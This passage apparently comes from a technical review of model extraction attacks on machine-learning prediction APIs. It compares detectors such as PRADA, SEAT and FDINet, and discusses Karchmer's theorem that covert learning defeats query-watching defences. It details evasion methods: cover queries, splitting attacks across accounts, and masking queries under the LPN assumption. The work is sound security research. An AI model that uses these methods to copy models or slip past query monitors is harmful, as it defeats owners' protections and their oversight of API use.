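| Generator, DaST | 16% | 85% | 100% |
| Honest clients | 9% | 4% | 0% |

PRADA was the best of the three against altered pictures, the kind of attack for which its inventors had shown the clearest spikes, but it was nearly useless against real pictures from another collection. Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, it flagged 28% of attack batches and 36% of honest ones. Yao and colleagues had set its threshold to give few false alarms on validation data, but the false-alarm rate was higher in the test.

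SEAT performed more evenly across attacks on the road-sign task, but its results also depended on the task. On face pictures, it caught 79% to 90% of batches from the attacks that altered or generated pictures, but none from the two that used real photographs.

In the same study, with batches of 50 queries, PRADA caught nothing and SEAT caught between 0% and 43%. PRADA's result is weak evidence about its quality, because the published algorithm doesn't test anything until it has more than 100 distances. SEAT's low rates are more informative, although an owner who watched an account for several batches would have more than one chance to catch it.

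Each of these comparisons comes from researchers who were proposing a rival detector and who chose the attacks, the honest data and the thresholds. The rival did best overall in each one. Still, the two teams agree that PRADA is weak with real pictures, and its design explains why it would be.

### Who are the honest customers?

The honest queries used to test PRADA, the security margin, SAME, FDINet and ADD came from public datasets, not from recordings of real customers. Most were from the part of the victim's dataset held out of training, although PRADA was also tested with random pixels. Sampling from these datasets makes the honest queries unusually similar to the reference data and removes the order in which people send things. A customer may upload the same photograph twice because the connection failed, or send 200 pictures taken with one camera in one afternoon. Random draws from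 a dataset contain few such patterns.

The image sequences in PRADA's evaluation show that the order of queries alone can cause false alarms. Every picture was a genuine road sign from the benchmark, and the only unusual thing was that pictures of the same sign arrived together. The USPS test shows that the source of the pictures also matters. But USPS is only one alternative source, and a detector that handles its digits may still fail on digits photographed with a phone.

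The choice of data also limits what the tests can show about intent. An attacker using Knockoff Nets and an honest customer might both send road signs from another country, and the researcher decides which of them the images represent. The FDINet experiment counted road signs from another collection as attacks, while the PRADA experiment counted Belgian road signs sent to a model for German ones as honest traffic. A detector that treated foreign signs as suspicious would catch more attacks in the first experiment but raise more false alarms in the second.

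An owner with real traffic could run a detector silently for several months and count how many established customers it flags. This would give a better estimate of the false positive rate than any of these benchmarks, though some of those customers might be attackers. Researchers have begun to collect suitable data for language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) cites WildChat, a collection of one million logs of people's interactions with ChatGPT.

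### Attackers who change their behaviour

Most of the detection rates above were measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. Xie and colleagues, for example, ran three published attacks against SAME without adapting them. An attacker who knows how a detector works may choose different queries to evade it, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the rates an owner should expect.

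Some researchers tested attackers who adapt. Juuti and colleagues and Quiring and colleagues found that adding innocuous cover queries could defeat PRADA entirely and the security margin at least partly, though the attacker would need many more queries. Yao and colleagues tried altering attack queries to make their features resemble those of the training photographs. The attacker had a few of the victim model's training examples and a publicly available network, but not the victim model itself.

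Yao and colleagues describe the result as a slight decrease in detection, which holds for most of the attacks. FDINet still caught about 85% to 87% of the altered-picture batches on road signs, down from 90%. But with one of the public networks, its detection rate for Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 32%, and for ActiveThief from 82% to 43%. On skin lesions, the rate for Knockoff Nets fell from 89% to as low as 56%. Attacks based on real pictures were already the hardest for FDINet on CIFAR-10, and they gained the most from adapting. The published results for this experiment cover only detection, not whether the altered queries still produced good copies.

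Splitting an attack across several accounts is a more basic problem for stream detectors. PRADA analyzes each client's queries separately, so, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker with enough accounts can get around it. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer detectors like SAME, which score a query the same way whichever account sends it. But such a detector can't detect a suspicious pattern made up of ordinary-looking queries.

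FDINet includes a test for accounts that work together. It compares the average distances in the queries of two accounts it has already flagged, and treats the accounts as partners if the difference is not statistically significant. Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them working together, and report that the test was more than 91% accurate for every attack.

This accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which pairs of accounts it covers. In the formula, *N* appears to be the number of accounts the attacker controls, as it is elsewhere in the paper. If so, the figure covers only pairs that really are partners, and labeling every pair as partners would score 100%. If it instead covers all 4,950 pairs among the 100 clients, only 190 are partners when 20 accounts work together, and labeling no pairs as partners would score 96%.

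The test also treats the lack of a detectable difference between two accounts as evidence that they are partners, which is less reliable when the accounts have sent few queries. Two unrelated attackers can also look like partners. FDINet had trouble separating Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief because both used the same pictures. Every client in the simulation sent 50,000 queries, the same total as the attacker in the single-account experiments. An attacker who split 50,000 queries among 20 accounts would send only 2,500 from each, and the simulation doesn't show how well FDINet would connect those accounts.

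## What does it cost an attacker to look ordinary?

An attacker can hide informative queries among innocuous ones, or run the attack itself on realistic inputs. Researchers have measured the burden of the first approach mostly in extra queries, and it can be heavy. Realistic inputs are often just as informative, but the attacker has to find a source of them.

### Cover traffic

PRADA raises an alarm when the distances between a client's queries stop following a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues estimated what it would take to hide attacks from it by calculating how many extra distances would make the whole list look normally distributed again. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely, including its secret threshold.

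| Attack | Victim | Attack queries | Cover queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures (Papernot and colleagues) | Digits | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| T-RND | Digits | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Line search | Digits | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Altered pictures (Papernot and colleagues) | Road signs | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| T-RND | Road signs | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Color | Road signs | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
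| Line search | Road signs | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

The number of cover queries an attacker needs depends on how many false alarms the model's owner will accept. The 300% overhead for T-RND on road signs applies only at the highest threshold, which caused many false alarms on image sequences. At the two lower thresholds, T-RND needed no cover queries.

These figures are all lower bounds, because Juuti and colleagues worked only with distances and never produced the queries. When they tried to make pictures with suitable distances, every method they describe failed. One method became too slow after about 50 pictures, because it had to try thousands to find each usable one. The table doesn't include that computing time.

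It also leaves out price and rate limits, which can matter more than the percentages. At the hundredth of a cent per prediction that Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon, the most expensive attack in the table would cost $1 without cover and $11 with it, which would deter hardly anyone. But if the owner allowed 1,000 queries a day, cover would stretch the attack from 10 days to 110, and the owner might have replaced the model by then. An account that sends 110,000 queries may also attract attention for its volume alone.

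A query that evades one detector may not evade another. An image made to be the right distance from earlier ones doesn't necessarily look like a road sign, so a filter that checks each query separately could still flag it.

The security margin is a defense that watches for queries close to a decision tree's boundaries. Its designers tested it against an attacker who actually sent cover queries, 40 with random values for every query that served the attack. On the smallest dataset, the attacker recovered the whole tree but needed 4,412 queries, compared with 108 for an undefended tree. On two datasets of middling difficulty, the attacker recovered a little under half of the leaves before the monitor blocked the account.

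Cover queries did not help on the other two. For a tree that rates wines, the attacker recovered 11% of the leaves with or without them. With cover, the attacker sent 37,406 queries, but only about 910 served the attack, roughly as many as the monitor had allowed without cover. The monitor averages over leaves, so cover queries have to reach nearly all of them, and random values tend to miss the small ones.

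Realistic cover worked much better. With a tenth of the training data as cover, and still sending 40 cover queries per attack query, the attacker recovered 43% of the wine tree. With half of the training data, five cover queries per attack query were enough to recover all of it. But an attacker who holds half of the victim's training data could use those records for the attack itself.

### Real pictures and altered ones

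Juuti and colleagues also measured how much real pictures contribute to a copy. The pictures came from the same collection as the victim's training data, but the victim had not trained on them. They averaged agreement over classes, so rare road signs count as much as common ones. With five real digits per class, the copy reached about 70% agreement, and with fifty it reached 93%. For road signs, the same increase raised agreement from about 18% to 47%.

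The attacks started from ten real pictures per class and then added synthetic queries. For digits, the 100 real pictures gave 83% agreement, and 102,300 synthetic queries raised it to 98%. For road signs, the 430 real pictures gave 32% agreement, and about 110,450 synthetic queries raised it to 48% with T-RND and to 63% with Color, which randomly shifts the colours of existing pictures.

In the road-sign experiments, increasing the real pictures from ten to fifty per class took 1,720 more queries and raised agreement by 15 points. T-RND needed about 64 times as many synthetic queries for a similar gain. Juuti and colleagues conclude that synthetic queries help a good deal but are less efficient than natural ones, and that high agreement requires some natural queries.

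The rate at which synthetic queries substitute for real pictures is specific to this experiment, because Color got much more from the same number of synthetic queries. The real pictures were also less varied than their number suggests. The attacker's pool held 2,580 pictures, an average of 60 per class, and the dataset contains up to 30 pictures of each physical sign. Fifty pictures of a class may therefore have shown only two or three different signs. A more varied set would probably have made real pictures look even better.

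Queries that weren't based on real images did worst. The line-search attack started from random pixels and sent more than 100,000 queries, but reached only 6.3% agreement on digits and 0.2% on road signs. When the test inputs were also random pixels, it had the best agreement of the attacks compared on the digit model. It had learned about the parts of the input space it queried, which don't contain digits.

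Color had higher agreement than T-RND, but T-RND produced more effective adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues measured how often an altered road sign made the victim model output a class the attacker had chosen. T-RND succeeded 84.8% of the time and Color 27.5%. T-RND was also harder for PRADA to detect. An attacker who wanted adversarial examples therefore faced no trade-off, but one who wanted to copy the model would have had to choose between higher agreement and a lower risk of detection.

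### Holding the victim's kind of data

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the value of good data from the value of clever queries. Their baseline attacker has a random, unlabeled part of the victim model's training set and queries the victim only with that data. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of the training images and 92.1% with half, compared with the victim's 95.5%. For a language model that judges how one sentence relates to another, the copy reached 77.9% and 81.9% with the same fractions, compared with the victim's 83.6%.

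More real data also meant more queries in that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of authenticity. A second experiment does. Shafran and colleagues fixed the budget at the size of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 queries, and filled whatever the real pictures didn't use with other inputs:

| Real CIFAR-10 pictures | Rest of the 50,000 queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
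| 500 | Random pixels | 47.2% |
| 500 | Photographs of house numbers | 75.3% |
| 5,000 | Random pixels | 82.6% |
| 5,000 | Nothing sent | 79.2% |

Replacing 4,500 noise images with 4,500 real pictures raised accuracy by 35 points without using more queries, but adding 45,000 noise images to 5,000 real pictures raised it by only about 3 points. For an attacker with half of the training set, none of the fillers tested added more than 1.4%.

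House numbers were far better filler than noise, even though they have nothing to do with animals and vehicles. Shafran and colleagues explain when such unrelated queries can help, using the example of a victim whose decision boundary is a single straight line. An answer anywhere along the line helps determine its slope, so a strange input is as useful as an ordinary one. If the line changes direction outside the region that customers use, and the attacker doesn't know where that region is, the attacker has to learn the outer segments too. By their count, one extra segment on each side raises the number of unknowns from one to five, and two on each side raise it to nine.

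A test of this idea used a modified victim model that gave a consistent but wrong answer to any query it classified with low confidence. Attackers who relied on filler then did roughly as well as they would have with their real data alone, and sometimes worse. The effect was weaker for some language queries, because even nonsense made of real English words often got a confident answer, which the modification didn't change.

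Shafran and colleagues built this as a measuring tool and didn't test any detector. Still, it shows how easily a query can pass as ordinary when the check is weak. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the CIFAR-10 model would have accepted 59% of random-pixel images while rejecting 4.7% of genuine test pictures. Flattening the model's probabilities excluded almost all the random-pixel images, but also led the model to reject 15.9% of the genuine pictures.

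The evidence that access to data matters more than the choice of queries is thinner. Shafran and colleagues cite research on active learning in which the best selection methods improved CIFAR-10 results by up to 7% when the learner could label 5% of the dataset, and by up to 5% when it could label 10%. They also compared random and adaptive selection on pictures of indoor scenes, birds and everyday objects, and extra queries again helped less as the attacker's share of real data grew. These results are reasonable evidence about attackers who have the right data, but selection could still matter a lot to an attacker who doesn't.

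### What is left to steal

An attacker who has real data may not need the victim model. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the victim's full probabilities, its predicted labels alone, or the dataset's true labels. With more than a little real data, all three kinds of copy reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at about the same speed. The victim had supplied only labels, which the attacker might buy elsewhere.

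Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost about $2,000 through Google's service or $2,400 through Amazon's, which charged four cents a picture. A data-free attack with 20 million queries is cheaper than Amazon's labelling only if each answer costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker who queries only 3,000 real pictures could pay up to 80 cents per answer before exceeding Amazon's price.

That comparison is too favourable to the attacker with real pictures, whose copy would be worse. The 3,000 pictures are 5% of the dataset, and even 10% of the training set gave only 79% accuracy. Five per cent was enough for easier tasks, such as recognising house numbers. Jagielski and colleagues' house-number attacker needed 250 labels, which would have cost $10 at four cents each.

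A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose that strange queries reveal nothing useful, so the attacker has to recognise which inputs belong to the victim's domain. An attacker who can do this reliably and also knows the labels can, in principle, already classify the inputs. If the attacker can recognise the inputs but doesn't know their labels, the attack provides only the labels. An attacker who can't recognise the right inputs has to collect data first. Shafran and colleagues conclude that much of the literature exaggerates the practical threat, because the attacker often bears costs similar to the owner's.

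Expensive labels are one of two large exceptions. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a case where the victim may be the cheapest source of labels. If a specialist charged $5 to read a scan, 3,000 labels would cost $15,000. A hospital that already holds the scans could instead send the victim entirely ordinary queries and save most of that money.

The other exception is an attacker who wants to copy the victim's behaviour, including its mistakes. Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy on the task, but a copy trained on true labels can't learn where the victim goes wrong. In the experiments by Juuti and colleagues, access to the victim's probabilities, rather than its labels alone, raised agreement by at most 3 points. But with fifty real digits per class, it raised the share of adversarial examples that fooled the victim from 48% to 65%.

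### Real data from the wrong domain

Many attackers will have plenty of real data, but of the wrong kind. Karmakar and Basu studied this case with Marich, which picks queries from a public dataset by uncertainty, variety and likely disagreement. The victim models returned only labels. This table compares Marich with the best competing method for choosing the same number of queries from the same pool. The figures come from the paper's results table, because its text gives different figures for some experiments.

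| Victim | Pool of queries | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Marich | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 91% | 74% | 53% |
| Digits, logistic regression | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 91% | 81% | 78% |
| Digits, neural network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 95% | 87% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 92% | 56% | 41% |
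| BBC news articles, language model | Other news articles | 1,070 | 99% | 87% | 76% |

Selection added 3 to 21 points here, so choosing queries well matters when the budget is small and the data don't match. Each selected query is also as real as the pool it came from. Karmakar and Basu don't report simple label agreement, but they found that the copies' probabilities were two to four times closer to the victim's, measured by KL divergence, than those of copies made with rival methods.

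In the two logistic regression rows, photographs of aeroplanes and cats produced a better copy than handwritten letters did, with about half as many queries, even though letters look much more like digits. The straight-line example suggests a reason. Logistic regression has a flat boundary between any two classes, so inputs from anywhere can help to place it, and photographs vary in more of their pixels than pen strokes on a plain background do. This explanation wouldn't apply to a neural network with a complicated boundary.

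On CIFAR-10, Marich reached 56%, well below the 79% that Shafran and colleagues got from 5,000 training pictures. Only part of that gap can be due to the pictures, because Shafran's attacker saw full probabilities, while Marich used only labels and trained a different kind of network from the victim's.

The main defence experiments in Karmakar and Basu used differential privacy, which adds noise during training or to the answers but doesn't screen queries, so they don't show how easily a defence that screens queries would detect Marich. The EMNIST letters sent to a digit model may well stand out, since SAME flagged nearly all of the EMNIST digits.

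### Pictures from a generative model

An attacker with no suitable data can now get some from an image generator. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt a generator such as DALL-E for pictures of each class the victim model recognises. The method is data-free in that the attacker collects nothing, but it depends on the generator's training data, an enormous set of captioned pictures from the internet. Ye and colleagues expect that set to cover the victim's domain if the generator and the victim do similar tasks. This is plausible for photographs of animals, but much less so for one factory's X-ray images of welds.

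Realistic pictures alone were not informative enough. Ye and colleagues found that a copy trained only on generated pictures performed worse than the victim, which they attribute to the pictures' overly distinctive features. A generator prompted for a cat tends to produce an obvious cat, whereas the victim's training data include many unclear ones. They therefore add increasingly noisy versions of a generated picture until the victim's answer changes. This brings back the boundary search and produces a cluster of near-copies of one picture, the kind of pattern that similarity-based detectors such as SEAT look for.

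A final step discards outliers, but it doesn't make the traffic look more ordinary. The attacker needs the victim's output for each picture to decide which to discard, so the owner has already received the odd ones. The discarded pictures also count towards the budget.

Ye and colleagues report results comparable to those of attacks that have access to the victim's training data and parameters. They describe the attacker testing the copy on generated pictures held out from training. A good score on those pictures could overstate how well the copy handles real ones, because of the same distinctiveness that made generated pictures unsuitable for training.

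### Graphs with missing pieces

Some inputs are partly real and partly invented. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers models that take a graph, which is a set of linked items, such as research papers joined by citations. The victim model converts an item and its neighbourhood into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then classifies the item by finding the class description with the closest embedding. The attacker trains a copy to return the same embeddings by minimising the squared difference between the copy's embeddings and the victim's.

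In one of the six scenarios, the attacker knows the attributes of only a few items and their immediate neighbourhoods, and has to make up the missing attributes before the victim will accept the graph. In another, the attacker can send only a fixed number of queries and must choose which parts of the graph to send. A detector for such queries would have to check both an item's attributes and its neighbours, because an item with believable attributes can still have neighbours that it would never have in a real graph.

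Xu and colleagues report accuracy close to the victim's in all six scenarios. Their best-known figure, an average accuracy loss of only 0.0015 for 0.07% of the original training time, comes from full extraction, where the attacker has the training graphs and an unlimited budget, so it doesn't measure how well the attack works with invented attributes. The attack is also hard to compare with the others because each answer is an embedding, which contains a list of numbers, while Marich received a single label.

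In full extraction, making queries look normal conflicts very little with making them useful. Graphs of this kind are publicly available, so the attacker can send real ones. The owner paid for the accompanying text summaries and keeps them private, but the attacker doesn't need them to send queries.

### Budgets and results by source

| Source of queries | How ordinary they look | Queries | Result |
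|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, then line search | Not recognisable as digits | 102,400 | 6% agreement on digits |
| Generator trained on disagreement (Truong and colleagues) | Unlikely to be recognisable | 20 million | 92% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| 100 real digits and altered copies (T-RND) | Real at first, then visibly altered | 102,400 | 98% agreement on digits |
| Real digits, fifty per class | From the same collection as the training data | 500 | 93% agreement on digits |
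| A tenth of the victim's training pictures | Identical to the reference data | 5,000 | 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10; victim 96% |
| Public photographs chosen by Marich | Real, but with other subjects | 8,429 | 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10; victim 92% |
| Pictures from an image generator, with noisy versions | Plausible at first, then increasingly noisy | One for every candidate, kept or discarded | Reported as comparable to attacks with the training data |

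The rows can't be ranked against each other, because they differ in victim, kind of answer and measure of success. Training settings can also matter more than the choice of queries. When Juuti and colleagues trained copies on ten real digits per class, agreement was 40% using the fixed settings from Papernot and colleagues' attack and 83% using settings tuned by cross-validation.

Only the line-search and T-RND attacks in this table were tested against PRADA in the same study that measured the copies they produced. The fifty real digits per class were never tested against it as an attack, because PRADA's evaluation counted such pictures as legitimate traffic.

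## Can a defence that only watches queries succeed in principle?

Researchers have tested detectors against particular attacks, but a good test result can't rule out a cleverer attack. In 2023 Ari Karchmer asked whether a detector could be proved secure. To cover many detectors at once, he defined an abstract observational defence, which is roughly any procedure that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It may compute any statistic, but it can respond only by ceasing to serve the client.

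Karchmer requires a defence to be complete, meaning that innocent clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since an owner can achieve completeness by serving everyone or soundness by serving nobody.

Completeness resembles a low false positive rate. Soundness is much more demanding than a high detection rate, because it has to hold against every efficient attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

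### When watching would be enough

A simple argument suggests that such a defence could work. Suppose the defence serves only clients whose queries look like random draws from ordinary traffic. An accepted client's queries and answers then look like random examples, meaning ordinary inputs labelled by the victim model. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from random examples, it seems that no accepted client can copy it.

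The argument depends on average-case hardness, meaning that most models of the relevant kind are hard to learn. If only the worst-case models were hard to learn, the owner's model might be one of the easy ones.

This premise fits machine learning poorly, because the owner usually trained the model on examples, so at least one algorithm learned the task from them. An attacker with a similar collection could run the same algorithm on the victim's answers without sending any odd queries. The premise is more plausible if the owner had far more data or computing power than any attacker, or if the attacker wants an exact copy and not just an accurate one.

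A defence that only watches queries clearly fails for some language classifiers. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied classifiers that pass text through a public encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, and then through a private final layer. When the owner had left the encoder unchanged, a small number of ordinary queries was enough to make a faithful copy. If the API returns raw scores, an attacker can use ordinary queries to solve for a linear final layer, just as for a logistic regression.

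At the other extreme, some models cannot be copied efficiently, even with freely chosen queries. Ozer and Yun (2026) point out in *Privacy*, lecture notes from an MIT course, that a neural network with only a few layers can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient client can tell from random outputs. The owner of such a model needs no detector, but the model would be an unusual product because nobody could have trained it from examples either.

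An observational defence is therefore most useful for a model that is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

### Learning parity with noise

In learning theory, a membership query is an input that the learner chooses and asks to have labelled, so an extraction attacker is a learner with membership queries. Parity functions illustrate how much these queries can help. Suppose a model takes *n* features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the features in a secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the model never makes mistakes, slightly more than *n* random examples usually give enough linear equations to find the subset.

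Random mistakes make the problem much harder. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. A learner could pick 10,000 examples and solve the equations, but this works only if all the answers are right, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10^44. The Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples, or even tell the noisy answers from coin flips. According to Ozer and Yun, the fastest known algorithm takes about 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps for *n* features.

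The same problem is easy when the learner can choose its queries. Ozer and Yun describe a learner who sends a random input, then sends it again with one feature flipped. If the two answers differ, that feature is probably in the subset. Repeating this a few times for each feature corrects for the mistakes. In the example with 10,000 features, the learner can find the whole subset with 99% confidence using about 180,000 queries.

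However, those queries come in pairs that differ in a single feature, and a stream detector could easily look for such pairs. The owner of a noisy parity model therefore seems able to defend it, because random examples are safe to answer and the known way of asking more useful questions is easy to detect.

### Hiding the useful queries

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed how to remove that trace. Their motivating example was a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to run experiments but doesn't want the laboratory to learn anything valuable from them. They also noted that extraction monitors such as PRADA watch queries in much the same way. As far as they knew, every earlier learning algorithm with membership queries let an observer learn the function just by watching.

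A covert learner must meet two conditions. First, with high probability, it must find a rule close to the best one in the class it is considering. Second, an efficient program, called a simulator, must be able to produce a fake record of the learner's queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The simulator is given only random examples, not the class of rules the learner is considering. An efficient observer therefore can't work out anything by watching the learner that it couldn't work out from random examples.

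Canetti and Karchmer do this for noisy parities by masking each query. For example, suppose a model has four features and its secret subset contains features 1 and 3. The learner wants to know whether feature 3 is in the subset, which the answer to 0010 would reveal.

1. The learner sends some random inputs, including 1101 and 0110. The model answers 1 to both.
2. The learner secretly picks these two and adds them feature by feature, with 1 + 1 = 0, which gives 1011.
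3. Adding the query of interest, 0010, gives 1001. The learner sends this, and the model answers 1.
4. Adding inputs in this way also adds their parities, so the learner subtracts the two earlier answers. They cancel, which leaves 1, so feature 3 is in the subset.

The learner also flips a few random features before sending the masked query. In this example, flipping feature 2 doesn't change the answer, but flipping feature 1 reverses it. The flips are necessary because without them an observer could use linear equations to look for the combination of earlier inputs. With them, telling a masked query from a random input amounts to solving an LPN problem.

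These flips and the model's own mistakes make each decoded answer only slightly more reliable than a guess. Canetti and Karchmer prove that each answer is right more than 50.1% of the time, so the learner repeats each question under fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

A model's owner, unlike the laboratory, already knows the function, but this doesn't help the owner detect the learner, because the masks don't depend on the function. The owner also can't detect the learner by looking for queries that depend on earlier answers, since the learner can prepare all the queries in advance.

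For noisy parities, Canetti and Karchmer assume that LPN is hard when a fraction 1/√*n* of the answers are wrong, and that each feature belongs to the secret subset at random with probability 1/√*n*. Their result for decision trees covers any function that a tree of polynomial size (roughly, the number of leaves) can compute. The inputs are uniformly random binary strings. The copy's error is at most four times that of the best tree of that size, plus a margin ε that the learner chooses. If the victim is itself such a tree, the best tree makes no errors, so the copy's error is at most ε.

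The learner copies a tree by finding parities that predict the tree's answers slightly better than chance and combining them in a weighted vote. This works because a few parities on small sets of features can approximate a small tree well. The masks flip each feature with probability 1/8, which weakens the signal from a parity on *k* features by a factor of (3/4)^*k*. About 4% of the signal remains for 11 features, but less than a millionth remains for 50, so the method can recover only parities on small sets.

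The result for trees needs a stronger version of the LPN assumption, called subexponential hardness. Under this assumption, solving LPN with a constant share of wrong answers takes more than 2^(*c*√*n*) steps for every constant *c*, once *n* is large enough. The best known attacks are far too slow to contradict it. Ignoring constants, the threshold for 10,000 features would be about 2^100 steps, while the fastest algorithm that Ozer and Yun cite would take about 2^750.

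### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer used covert learning to prove a limit on observational defences. If a polynomial-size decision tree can compute a model, then no efficient observational defence for that model can be sound while satisfying a basic form of completeness, unless the subexponential LPN assumption is false.

Under the LPN assumption, no efficient test can tell whether a batch of strings is random or masked. An efficient defence that flagged 1% of clients who send random inputs but 51% of covert learners would be such a test, because it would flag masked batches much more often. An efficient defence must therefore flag covert learners at almost the same rate as clients who send random inputs. If it serves those clients, it also serves the covert learners, who finish their queries and obtain an accurate copy.

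The argument for observational defences fails because an accepted client knows how it made its queries, even if they look random to the owner. The client can use its private masks to turn apparently random answers into useful ones. Soundness would require queries to be as uninformative to the client as they look to the owner, and an efficient detector can't check that.

Karchmer's attack also works when the attacker does not know which defence the owner uses. The attackers who used cover traffic against PRADA, by contrast, knew its threshold and adjusted their queries to it.

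For some functions, even a model owner with unlimited computing power couldn't detect extraction by watching queries. Canetti and Karchmer consider functions that depend on at most about log *n* of their *n* features, and a learner who already holds random labelled examples that the owner hasn't seen. The learner flips one randomly chosen feature in each private example and queries the result. If the answer differs from the original label, that feature matters. Because the private examples are uniformly random, the altered ones are too, so the owner sees only uniformly random queries.

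Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter. If flipping any of the ten always changes the answer, finding them all with 99% confidence takes about 7,000 queries. In the worst case, flipping one changes the answer in only one of the 512 settings of the other nine, and finding them all takes about 3.5 million queries.

An attacker could obtain the private examples by using two accounts, one to send random inputs and the other to send altered copies of them. Each account's traffic would be perfectly random on its own, so no detector that judges accounts separately could identify the attack. A detector that compared the accounts could find pairs of inputs that differ in one feature.

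### Which models and inputs the theorem covers

Decision trees are common in practice, but limiting them to polynomial size restricts which functions they can represent. A function that depends on only 10 of 1,024 features fits in a tree with at most 1,024 leaves. A parity of 20 features needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million, and each added feature doubles the number. Combining ten trees of 100 leaves each into one tree could take as many as 10^20 leaves. There is also no reason to expect a small tree to reproduce a network that classifies photographs.

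If the assumption holds, the theorem rules out an efficient observational defence that is complete and sound for every model, because such a defence would have to work for small decision trees. A defence designed for one kind of neural network could still be sound.

The restriction on inputs matters more for whether informative queries can look authentic. Covert learning for trees hides queries among uniformly random strings, in which each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the others. Real customers don't send such strings. If a lender's model had the features "under 21" and "retired", a quarter of uniformly random applicants would be both, and a filter could flag them. On a road-sign model, masked queries would look like static. They would blend in only if the owner also accepted clients who send random pixels, as PRADA does.

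Karchmer extended covert learning to what he calls concise product distributions. In a product distribution the features are still independent, but they need not be evenly split, so 3% of applicants could be retired, for example. The extension applies only to functions of about log *n* features, not to all polynomial-size trees. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and for text, where each word depends on the words around it.

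Canetti and Karchmer mention an earlier learning model in which every query must be a random example with no more than a fixed number of features flipped. Such queries look roughly ordinary, as in attacks that alter real pictures, but an observer may still be able to recognise them.

For image and language models, such as a road-sign classifier, the theorem therefore doesn't prove that a covert attack exists, and the argument for observational defences doesn't rule one out.

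### What polynomial means in practice

An attack can be efficient in theory and still need far too many queries. If the secret subset in the earlier noisy parity with 10,000 features contains 100 of them, each decoded answer is right about 50.9% of the time, so a reliable majority vote takes about 73,000 repetitions. In each repetition, the learner sends 10,000 random inputs and, if it tests every feature, 10,000 masked ones. The total is about 1.5 billion queries, compared with 180,000 for the learner who doesn't hide. At a hundredth of a cent per query, hiding raises the cost from $18 to about $146,000.

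Using fewer features reduces the resources the attack needs but can expose it, because LPN is assumed to be hard only for large *n*. With 100 features, the learner flips each feature with probability 10% and includes each of the 100 random inputs with the same probability. A mask therefore has 200 secret bits, most of them zero. The observer can guess that a particular 100 of them are all zero, solve for the rest and check whether the result has few ones. The guess is right about once in 38,000 tries, and an ordinary computer can make that many quickly. With 10,000 features, the corresponding chance is about 2 in 10^44.

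Trees are worse, because for a tree of size 10 and an error of 10%, the algorithm by Canetti and Karchmer looks for correlations as small as about 0.00005. Detecting one takes hundreds of millions of answers even without masks. For a parity on 11 features, the weakened signal multiplies that by about 560, to more than 100 billion. These thresholds come from a worst-case proof, so a better algorithm or analysis might greatly reduce the number. But in tests by Quiring and colleagues, ordinary attacks on small trees needed fewer than 10,000 queries.

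A detector can therefore fail the soundness requirement and still be useful, because it may stop the cheap attacks that people actually run and leave only attacks that cost more than the model is worth. The theorem gives no reason to think that covert learning is the cheapest way around any existing detector, and it doesn't rule out protecting a model by limiting how many queries each customer can send.

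### Theory since 2023

Anand, Caro, Karchmer and colleagues (2025) write in *Covert Quantum Learning* that the 2021 model of covert learning has not seen much progress in new algorithms. They suggest that its strong requirements and reliance on hardness assumptions may be the reason.

They also explain why the original model needs such assumptions. If a function were easy to learn from random examples, the learner could just send random inputs, and a simulator could trivially produce the same record. Covert learning would be possible but would add nothing. An observer with unlimited computing power could likewise learn the function from random examples alone.

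Anand and colleagues separate hiding the function from hiding the learner's strategy, which the 2021 definition combines. When the observer is the model's owner, only hiding the strategy matters. They show that a learner can sometimes do this without any hardness assumption. In their introductory example, a server answers queries for average values over a dataset, and the learner wants the average of a secret polynomial. The learner asks for the average of each term, such as *x*₁*x*₂, and combines the answers privately, which hides the coefficients. In a further step, it uses randomness to hide which terms the polynomial contains.

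That example doesn't transfer directly to extraction, because a prediction API answers single inputs rather than reporting averages over a dataset. Most of the other results concern learners who obtain quantum data from a remote provider, and none provides a covert way to copy an image or language model.

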